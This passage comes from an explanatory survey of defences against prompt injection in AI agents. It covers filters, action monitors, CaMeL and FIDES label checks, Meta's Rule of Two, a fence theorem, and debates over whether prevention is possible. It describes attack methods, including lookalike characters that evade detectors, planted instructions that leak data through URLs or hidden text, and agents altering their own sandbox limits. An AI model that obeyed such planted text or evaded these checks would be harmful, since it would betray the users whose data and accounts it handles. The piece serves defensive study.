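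A filter is meant to remove planted instructions before they reach the main model. DataFilter, developed by Wang and colleagues, is a small language model trained on simulated injections. It removes only instructions unrelated to the user's request. Attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with DataFilter, 5.9% with PromptArmor (a filter built on a general-purpose model), and 22.8% with "sandwich prompting", which repeats the user's request after the outside text.

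A filter may miss an instruction that the main model can still follow. Kashyap and colleagues cite a study in which attackers replaced letters with similar-looking numbers. Up to 100% of the altered texts got past commercial detectors from Microsoft and Meta, and the target model still followed the instructions in them.

### Checking each action

A defence can check the agent's actions without having to recognise the attack text. AttriGuard (He et al.) tests whether outside text is the reason for a tool call. Before the agent makes a call, the software reruns the step with a version of the outside text that keeps the facts but weakens anything that reads like a command. If the model still proposes much the same call, the software allows it. In the rerun, the model should still propose the lunch booking that Alice asked for, but it should no longer propose forwarding her mail because of an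 injected order.

No fixed attack in the tests got past AttriGuard. It reduced the agents' usefulness by about 3% and roughly doubled their token use. An attacker who knew the defence and could try many texts succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences. AttriGuard is not provably secure, as He et al. acknowledge.

Blocking a suspicious call can leave the user's task unfinished. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison, but then cleans the suspect text and lets the agent continue. In tests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed 76.1% of user tasks while under attack. The software also raised false alarms on 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless tasks, which would correspond to two to five of AgentDojo's 97. If Alice gave her assistant 20 tasks a day, she would see between two false alarms a week and about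 one a day. Cleaning the text makes each false alarm less disruptive than a refusal, provided it doesn't remove something she needed.

Kashyap and colleagues moved the check down to the operating system. Their program, Argus, monitors the files an agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes, and blocks any of these actions that don't fit the user's request. Attackers can't hide a connection from Argus by rewording the instruction that leads to it. Argus stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and agents still completed at least 96.8% of harmless tasks. It suits agents that run commands on a computer, but would probably help less with a cloud calendar, where a harmful change and a harmless one can both look like an ordinary connection to the same service.

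### A plan made before reading

All of these checks rely on a judgement that can be wrong. A plan-then-execute agent instead decides on its tool calls before it reads anything a stranger could have written, so a planted instruction can't add a call. But the agent still has to get facts from untrusted text such as an email, and the model that extracts them can be fooled.

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern as a defence against prompt injection in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the planner can refer to these by name without seeing their contents.

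CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check on where each value came from. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send the budget to the address that Bob gives in his last email. Bob's email quotes a stranger's message, which contains a planted instruction to give a different address. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's design, the task would go roughly like this:

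1. The planning model reads Alice's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address does Bob give?", email)
budget = get_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
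3. The quarantined model reads the email, falls for the planted instruction and returns the stranger's address. It can't send anything because it has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records its source. It also tags the budget with a list of people who may read it, which includes Alice and Bob.
5. Before sending, the interpreter gives the proposed call and its tags to a policy, a small program that answers "allow" or "deny". The stranger is not on the budget's list of readers, so the policy denies the call, and CaMeL asks Alice to confirm before it goes any further.

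The tag on the address matters because a valid address looks the same whoever supplied it. In a similar email task in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the extracted recipient stays labelled as untrusted all the way to the "to" field. A sandbox only restricts which services an agent can reach, so it would not have this information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a sandbox permits email, an injection can still send secrets in a plausible message.

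CaMeL doesn't make the quarantined model's answer correct. If the planted instruction had named a colleague who was allowed to read the budget, the policy would have let the call through, and the wrong person would have received the file.

A program can also leak private information through the branch it takes. Dongol describes an agent that asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so the tag check passes, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. The attacker learns one bit about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol did not analyse that mode.

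### Trust labels in FIDES

CaMeL's planning model writes its program without seeing what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time. Every piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the more restrictive label:

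`trusted + untrusted = untrusted`

`readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y`

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Software checks the labels before each tool call. It permits a consequential action only if the agent decided on it without reading untrusted text, and it permits a message only if every recipient may read the contents. A developer can require either condition or both. The recipient condition alone would not prevent injection. A planted instruction could still make the agent send a message, but only to people allowed to read its contents.

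FIDES keeps its planner's context trusted by replacing untrusted results with variables. If Alice asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, a quarantined model writes the summary and the planner sends the variable that contains it. The planner can also open a variable, but doing so makes its whole context untrusted, and the software will then refuse many later calls.

Some tasks require information from an email before the planner can choose the next step. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model can give the planner a single yes or no, and a policy may treat such a short answer as safe. A stranger can then make the assistant create an event that nobody requested, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their benchmark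 tests, so their results don't show how well this step works.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Labels require somebody to classify an agent's data and write policies for its tools. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler guideline. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
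- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

This rule is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property includes any change, so it also covers an injection that deletes a meeting or opens a window. Meta's example is Email-Bot, an email assistant that starts with all three properties. The table shows the effect of removing each one, and a problem that remains.

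| Property removed | What changes for Email-Bot | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | An attacker takes over a friend's account |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | It can't do the job its user wanted |
| Outside action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | A planted instruction names a trusted recipient |

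The last problem is a realistic one, since the October 2026 invoice emails named the victim company's own accounts department as the recipient.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. For example, it might browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of injection, such as a misleading answer, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

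### The fence theorem

Giving up a tool partway through a task works only if the agent does so early enough. Dongol proved when the agent must do this, using an agent called the Leaky Summariser. Alice asks it to summarise an email. It looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also open web pages, which this task doesn't require. The email contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's site with the account number added to the address. If the model obeys, the attacker can read the number in the site's records.

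The remedy is a "fence". As soon as the agent reads the email, the runtime monitor takes away its tool for opening web pages. The model can still try to follow the instructions in the email, but the monitor blocks the call and no data reaches the attacker. Alice still gets her summary because her task doesn't need that tool.

Dongol then varied the moment at which an agent loses its ability to send messages:

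| Version | Order of events | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Reads the email, reads the secret, loses the tool | The secret |
| Middle fence | Reads the email, loses the tool, reads the secret | Anything already in the agent's memory |
| Early fence | Loses the tool, reads the email, reads the secret | Nothing |

An agent can still leak private data if the system blocks outgoing messages after the agent reads an untrusted email but before it reads a secret. The block keeps the agent from sending that secret, but the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, and it can follow the email's instructions to send that data before the block takes effect.

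The fence theorem generalises the early fence to every plan. Suppose that, by the first untrusted read, the monitor has permanently revoked every tool that an injection could call. The agent is then relatively secure, so it leaks only what an agent immune to planted instructions would also leak. In outline, the proof is that the two agents differ only in the calls that planted instructions cause. The monitor refuses all of those calls, so the attacker sees the same thing from both agents.

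The tools have to stay revoked because the planted text stays in the context. If an assistant handles one email after another and gets its sending tool back each time, the model can follow instructions in an old email during a new task. Dongol proved that restoring the tools is safe if the software first starts a new session and clears everything the model has kept from untrusted text.

The theorem also depends on some technical assumptions:

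- Each planted instruction causes a single tool call. If it can run a whole program, that program might overwrite a value that the plan later sends.
- The moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's refusals. A real model could react to either.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see refusals.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their timing. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak by itself.

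The theorem also has the same limits as relative security. It doesn't cover injections that do harm without leaking anything, poisoned tool descriptions, systems of several agents, or agents without a fixed plan, which include many of the flexible agents that people most want to use.

### Approving a tool or a message

A fence would stop Alice's assistant from replying to an email after reading it. Designers usually get around this by letting the assistant reply if Alice approves, but how useful her approval is depends on what she approves.

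Suppose the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and her approval lets the assistant use the sending tool once. A planted instruction tells the model to send out Alice's private data. If the model obeys after she approves the reply but before the assistant sends it, the monitor lets the data go because her approval permits one use of the tool. That use exhausts the approval, so the monitor then blocks her reply.

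If Alice approves the exact message instead, the monitor blocks any call with different contents, so an injection can send only the message she has already approved. Dongol proved that this is secure against injections that try to send messages, provided the model eventually stops obeying the planted instruction. A small leak remains if the attacker can measure timing. When the private data matches the approved reply, an injected copy goes out slightly early, so the attacker can tell that the two are the same.

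The proof assumes that Alice's approval can be trusted, so she has to see what she is approving. In the WhatsApp attack on Cursor, the confirmation box contained the stolen chat history, but so far to the right that the user could easily miss it. The software would have sent exactly the message that the user approved, including the chat history.

### Tasks the agent can no longer finish

These designs reduce an agent's usefulness most when it has to act on something it has just read. Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks a GPT-4o agent completed when it was not under attack.

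| Setting | No label checks | Label checks on an ordinary agent | Label checks with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With label checks on, none of the attacks achieved its aim, but the average share of tasks completed across the four settings fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES. Some failures were intentional. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the software should refuse to make a payment on that basis. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up variables or opened them unnecessarily. OpenAI's o1 model did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, so stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes.

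Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as requiring the planner to read data before it can choose its next step. These include about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks but 5% of the office ones. If the planner can't read such data, an organisation could therefore lose very little or almost half of what it wanted from an agent, depending on the work.

In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped every fixed attack, but it cut usefulness by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens. Kashyap and colleagues note that developers also have to rebuild the part of an existing agent that connects the model to its tools, because the agent makes ordinary tool calls and CaMeL needs a program that its own interpreter can run.

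### Too many approvals

Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to these designs because it sets an agent bound by strict rules against an unprotected one that can act without approval. Real products such as OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot ask a person to confirm many consequential actions. The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each design needed, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the model.

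| Design | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Label checks on an ordinary agent | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If Alice's email contains a to-do list with ten items, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort but makes the single decision much more important. If the email also hides an instruction in white text on a white background, Alice might vouch for it without seeing it, and the software would then trust it.

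The counts assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. In practice, frequent requests lead people to approve without looking, which is called confirmation fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on this but didn't test it. Fewer requests should help, since people can give each one more attention, but how much is unknown. Label checks also don't catch an agent's own mistakes, so it may still need approval for risky actions even when no untrusted text is involved.

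### Text that goes missing

A model trained or filtered to resist injection can lose information without anyone noticing. Suppose Alice asks for a translation of customer reviews, and one review contains an order to ignore the others. A good translation includes that sentence. If the model leaves it out, an ordinary test would still count the result as a success because the model resisted the injection.

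Hermon and colleagues built the SecFid benchmark to detect such omissions. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a document that contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers the question outputs "California". One that treats the question as part of the document adds Stanford to its list, and one that ignores the question leaves Stanford out. The benchmark has 1,168 items of this kind, covering translation, editing, counting and lists of names.

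The researchers define security as the share of items on which the model doesn't obey, and fidelity as the share on which it doesn't ignore the planted text:

`security = 100% − obeyed`

`fidelity = 100% − ignored`

None of the 48 configurations scored well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% for fidelity but only 47.8% for security. With SecAlign training, its security score rose to 99.3%, but its fidelity score fell to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% for security and 67.7% for fidelity.

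The definition of fidelity makes this trade-off look worse than it is. A model that obeys the planted text hasn't ignored it, so a successful attack can count towards fidelity. The share of items on which the model processed the text as data is more informative. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with three defences: SecAlign, the training method described above; DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially optimised tokens to the prompt; and ASIDE, which gives data its own rotated embeddings.

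| Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because a model can translate a question and also answer it. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens are almost equally secure, so a company that compared only attack success rates would see little reason to prefer either one. But SecAlign made the model handle more of the planted text correctly than before, while DefensiveTokens mostly made the model leave it out.

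Further training recovered some of the missing text. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model to treat processing planted text as the best response, ignoring it as second best, and obeying it as the worst. On editing tasks, which were not part of this training, the model processed 80.6% of items correctly, up from 43.2%, and obeyed the planted text less than 1% of the time. The planted texts were fixed, so the test doesn't show whether the extra training made the model easier for an adaptive attacker to fool.

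Agents also lose text. In 252 tool-use scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never made the attacker's tool call, but their fidelity was only 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1%, respectively.

How much suppression is acceptable depends on the job. If a filter thinks that a sentence is malicious with probability α, Hermon and colleagues' model says to remove it when:

`α > cost of losing the sentence / (cost of losing the sentence + cost of obeying it)`

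A filter that removes suspected injections needs different thresholds for different tasks. If wrongly removing a sentence from a translation is nine times as bad as letting an injection hijack the translation, the filter should remove a sentence only when the probability that it is an injection is above 90%. If an agent that obeys the injection could empty a bank account, and that would be 99 times as bad as losing a legitimate sentence, the threshold should be 1%. If a company sells every customer a filter with the same threshold, it will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

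### What the companies combine

The large developers use several of these defences together. OpenAI trains its models to follow its chain of command, but its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells businesses that "Instructions alone are a weak defense". It recommends access that is limited to the task and expires quickly, checks outside the model, separate approval for sensitive actions, and records of who authorised what. In its example, a coding agent finds an instruction to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't add it to the finished product.

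Anthropic, Google and Microsoft combine filters or classifiers with limits on links or web addresses, and Google's Gemini also asks users to confirm sensitive actions. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot has a simpler rule in the Visual Studio Code editor. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its chat agent can make read-only tool calls by itself but needs the user's approval for any other tool call.

Rules about individual tools can still miss an action's consequences for the business. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay that supplier, and the price is within its limit, so each check would let the payment through. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

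## Whether prompt injection can be prevented in principle

Attackers have beaten most published defences, but that doesn't show a better one is impossible. Three papers from 2026 try to prove limits on what any defence can do. One is about claims an agent can't check, one about filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it, and one about the design of language models. None of them rules out protecting an agent with ordinary software that limits its actions.

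### A claim the agent can't check

In the earlier example, Alice's assistant may pay travel refunds once the department head has approved them. An employee emails to say that the head has approved a claim. The email is identical whether the head approved the claim or the employee made this up, and the assistant has no other information.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no policy can handle both cases correctly. Their proof has three premises:

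1. The assistant decides on the basis of what it observes, including the results of any checks.
2. It observes exactly the same thing when the claim is genuine as when an attacker has forged it.
3. Each case has a right answer, even if the assistant can't work out which case it is in.

Suppose the assistant pays with probability p after reading the email. Because it observes the same thing in both cases, p is the same in both:

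`P(pays the forged claim) + P(refuses the genuine claim) = p + (1 − p) = 1`

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. If the assistant follows a fixed rule, p is either 0 or 1, so it is certain to get one of the cases wrong.

Like a human clerk, the assistant can act only on what it observes. A clerk who had only the email would face the same choice, but the clerk can phone the department head, so companies can still pay refunds safely. The theorem is about missing information, and it would apply equally to a model that never mistook data for an instruction.

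The theorem's weakest premise is that the two cases look identical. If the assistant can look up the approval in a system that the employee can't write to, it sees different things in the two cases and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and they don't claim that every deployment contains a pair of identical-looking cases. Their informal reason for expecting such pairs is that attackers can invent an unlimited range of claims, while each kind of check covers only some of them. For example, an approvals system can't confirm that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere.

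The researchers' own experiment with adaptive emails suggests that checking the user's sent folder could catch many of these attacks. The attacker's most common method, which the researchers had advised, was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new email. The assistant in the test only had a tool for sending mail, but a real one could search the sent folder and find that the user never wrote the message.

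The premise that each case has a right answer can also be false, because people may disagree about whether a vague company policy authorises a payment. The theorem assumes the norm is given, so it can't be used to settle such disagreements.

The theorem also leaves out how often each error occurs and what it costs. Let q be the share of uncheckable claims that are forged. The assistant should pay them if:

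`q × cost of paying a forged claim < (1 − q) × cost of refusing a genuine one`

If a forged claim costs the company £300 and a wrong refusal costs £5 in extra paperwork, paying is cheaper when fewer than about 1.6% of claims are forged. But employees who notice that the assistant always pays may start to forge more claims, so it is usually better to check a claim than to guess, even if the guess is well chosen.

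### A filter that rewrites prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a "wrapper", software that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. They score every prompt by how badly the model would behave if it received it, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so a small change in the prompt makes only a small change in the rewritten version.
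- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, so every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The proof assumes that the score also changes smoothly, that some prompts are safe and some are not, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that no gap divides it into separate parts.

Suppose each prompt is a point on a line from 0 to 1, its score is its position, and it is safe if its score is below the threshold of 0.5. The wrapper has to leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. As these prompts get closer to 0.5, so do their rewritten versions, and because the wrapper is continuous, it has to leave 0.5 unchanged too. It therefore lets through a prompt that isn't safe.

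A wrapper can have any two of the properties:

| What the wrapper does on the line | Continuous? | Leaves safe prompts alone? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves prompts up to 0.5 alone and reflects the rest, so 0.6 becomes 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No, it fails at 0.5 |
| Leaves prompts below 0.5 alone and turns the rest into 0 | No, it jumps at 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Turns every prompt into 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes |

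Bhatt and colleagues checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, so the remaining doubt is whether real filters meet the assumptions. Most do not, because they are not continuous. A classifier that blocks suspicious emails may let one email through and stop another that is almost the same, a jump like the one in the second row. A filter that deletes sentences it considers malicious also jumps. Bhatt and colleagues accept this and exclude blocklists and systems that may refuse an input. They also exclude safety training, human review and filters on the model's output, so the theorems do not cover most of the defences that companies use.

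Connectedness is also doubtful, because real prompts are strings of tokens, with nothing halfway between one string and the next. Bhatt and colleagues fill the gaps with a continuous mathematical space, but the prompt that gets through may lie in one of those gaps. If the only real prompts on the line were 0.4 and 0.6, the reflecting wrapper would make both safe and fail only at 0.5, which is not a real prompt.

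Another version of the theorem covers finite sets of prompts and doesn't need continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every other prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is not very worrying, because a good filter does that. If it removes a planted instruction from an email, the model receives the same text as if the instruction had never been there. Software should keep a copy of the original email, since nobody can detect the attack from the cleaned version.

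Allowing the wrapper to change safe prompts slightly doesn't help much. If it may change a safe prompt's score by up to ε, some prompt will still score at least the threshold minus ε after wrapping. How much this matters depends on how the model behaves at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues point out that if the model politely refuses at that level, the theorem still holds but the result is harmless.

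They therefore add a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if danger rises steeply enough compared with how quickly the wrapper can reduce it. To test it, they mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour on a grid and simulated several wrappers. One smooth wrapper moved prompts almost sideways, with only a slight push towards safety. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. A wrapper that could make prompts jump up to eight cells made all 66 unsafe cells safe. The grid measured requests for harmful content, so the experiment is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection through a stranger's email.

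### Instructions and data in the same representation

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, from June 2026, concerns the model rather than a filter in front of it. It covers models that process instructions and data through the same internal representations and choose their actions from the result, with no enforced barrier between the two. Its proof combines three results:

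- Provenance: nobody can always tell from a representation alone whether it came from trusted or untrusted text.
- Exposure: untrusted text enters the calculation that chooses the agent's actions.
- Finite coverage: an attacker can encode the same content in endless ways, and good behaviour on the examples used in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The provenance result uses a standard formula for the lowest possible error rate when trusted and untrusted text are equally common:

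`lowest error rate = ½ × (1 − TV)`

TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of representation never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. At 0.9, even the best detector would be wrong 5% of the time. The overlap is certain for single words, which start with the same embedding whatever their source. But the model processes words in context, after their role labels, and the paper assumes, without proof, that the representations still overlap at that stage. The paper measured an average difference between system prompts and user messages inside a Llama model, but that measurement can't establish that the two overlap.

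The assumption is also open to doubt. Edelman and colleagues pointed out that a model could in principle rely on the special tokens around each message. The inseparability paper treats these tokens as forgeable, but they can be forged only when careless software lets untrusted text include them.

The exposure result applies to any useful assistant, because Alice wants Bob's email to affect the time of the lunch. It shows that a stranger's text can influence an action, but not that the stranger can choose the action.

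The finite-coverage result is also correct, and extra examples may not even help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times. But the finite-coverage result doesn't show that an agent will fail on untested inputs. A calculator tested on 1,000 sums may still get all the others right.

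The proof goes wrong at this point because the claim that training can't guarantee equal treatment of equivalent inputs doesn't imply that the model treats some of them differently. A model that refused every tool call, for example, would treat them all the same. The proof supports only the weaker conclusion that correct behaviour on a finite set of examples doesn't by itself guarantee equal treatment.

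The paper's standard of perfect prevention is also odd. It requires the probabilities of refusing, using a tool or writing to memory to be exactly the same for any two inputs with the same meaning. Suppose the assistant books the lunch 99.0% of the time after reading Bob's email, and 98.9% of the time if someone replaces a few letters with lookalike characters. The assistant fails the standard, although nobody has attacked Alice. An assistant would meet the standard if it forwarded her mail whenever a stranger asked, however the stranger encoded the request.

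The experiments don't fill the gap. Two small models refused all five attacks, and only the length and wording of their replies changed. The paper acknowledges that this is not a violation in the strict sense.

The paper's theorem does not cover designs that enforce a separation, such as those in which a program outside the model authorises tool calls. The paper cites ASIDE, which uses rotated embeddings, as an early example of the separation it calls for. But some attacks on ASIDE models still succeeded, so a model that the theorem does not cover can still be vulnerable.

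### What security officials and companies conclude

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed in the way SQL injection was. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise instructions and marking text as data are both attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make.

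Predicting the next token doesn't prevent a model from learning to tell instructions from data, and experiments with probes suggest that models partly learn this. But David C's point is about whether the distinction is enforced, and a learned distinction can fail on text unlike the training data. He therefore advises giving an agent that processes someone's text no more privileges than that person has, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. He fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 because few websites had protected themselves when they adopted databases.

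The NCSC has not told organisations to avoid agents. In May 2026, it and agencies from the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on the "careful adoption" of agents, according to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026). ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that the guidance recommends layered defences and strict access controls to reduce the likelihood of compromise.

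OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI trained an AI attacker to find weaknesses in the agent in its Atlas web browser. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI uses such discoveries to retrain the agent, and expects this to make attacks harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

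Three months later, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) said that detecting a sophisticated attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. This is close to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, without the mathematics. OpenAI concludes that an AI agent should have the same kinds of limits as a human support worker, whom customers also try to mislead. For instance, software can cap the refunds either can give.

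The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair a technical flaw in its agent. The objection has some force, since OpenAI sells the agent and benefits if customers regard the remaining risk as a normal part of life online. It applies less to the advice on limits, which leaves most of the work to the system's developers.

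Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor at Pillar Security, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference in June 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports his argument that models read everything as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable way to enforce different privileges for different parts of it. He wants organisations to put more effort into containing an agent that has already obeyed an injection, but he warned that containment can fail too. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the agent needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

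### Guarantees from outside the model

David C, OpenAI and Fogel all doubt that the model can be made fully reliable, and they recommend limits outside it. Dongol shows that such limits can sometimes give a guarantee. Under the conditions of the fence theorem, an injection can't leak anything extra, however persuasive it is. Dongol's method splits the proof into separate requirements for the agent and the monitor, so nobody has to prove that the model will recognise an attack.

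None of the impossibility arguments contradicts this. Bhatt and colleagues consider only software that rewrites prompts, and the inseparability paper explicitly exempts outside control of tools. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's trade-off still applies, but as lost usefulness, because such controls also block genuine replies.

Fogel's examples show how the guarantee could fail in practice. An agent that can rewrite the rules of its own sandbox doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

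### Perfect, adequate and safe

"No perfect defence" means that any defence will let some attack succeed or cause some legitimate request to fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian establish this for an agent that has to act on claims it can't check. The other two papers establish much less than their titles suggest.

An agent has "no adequate defence" against prompt injection if the attacks that still succeed would do more harm than its job is worth. A 1% attack success rate might be acceptable for an assistant that can only add lunches to a calendar, but ruinous for one that can pay any invoice. Test results alone therefore don't settle whether a defence is adequate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it said that even a 1% rate in a web browser was a "meaningful risk". By July 2026, Opus 5 had achieved a perfect score in the browser test, and The Decoder had run the headline *Opus 5 may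 have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

"No safe deployment" is a much stronger claim, because it means that no choice of tools, permissions and checks would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Decoder came close to making this claim about sensitive work when it wrote, in its article on OpenAI's admission, that agents are hard to justify for banking until someone fundamentally solves the flaw. That conclusion follows only if nothing outside the model can limit the loss. In the case of Alice's refunds, the payment software can limit it. If the software allows each employee at most £50 a month and pays only into the account on the payroll, false approvals can't cost the company more than £50 per employee each month, even if the assistant treats every email it reads as true.
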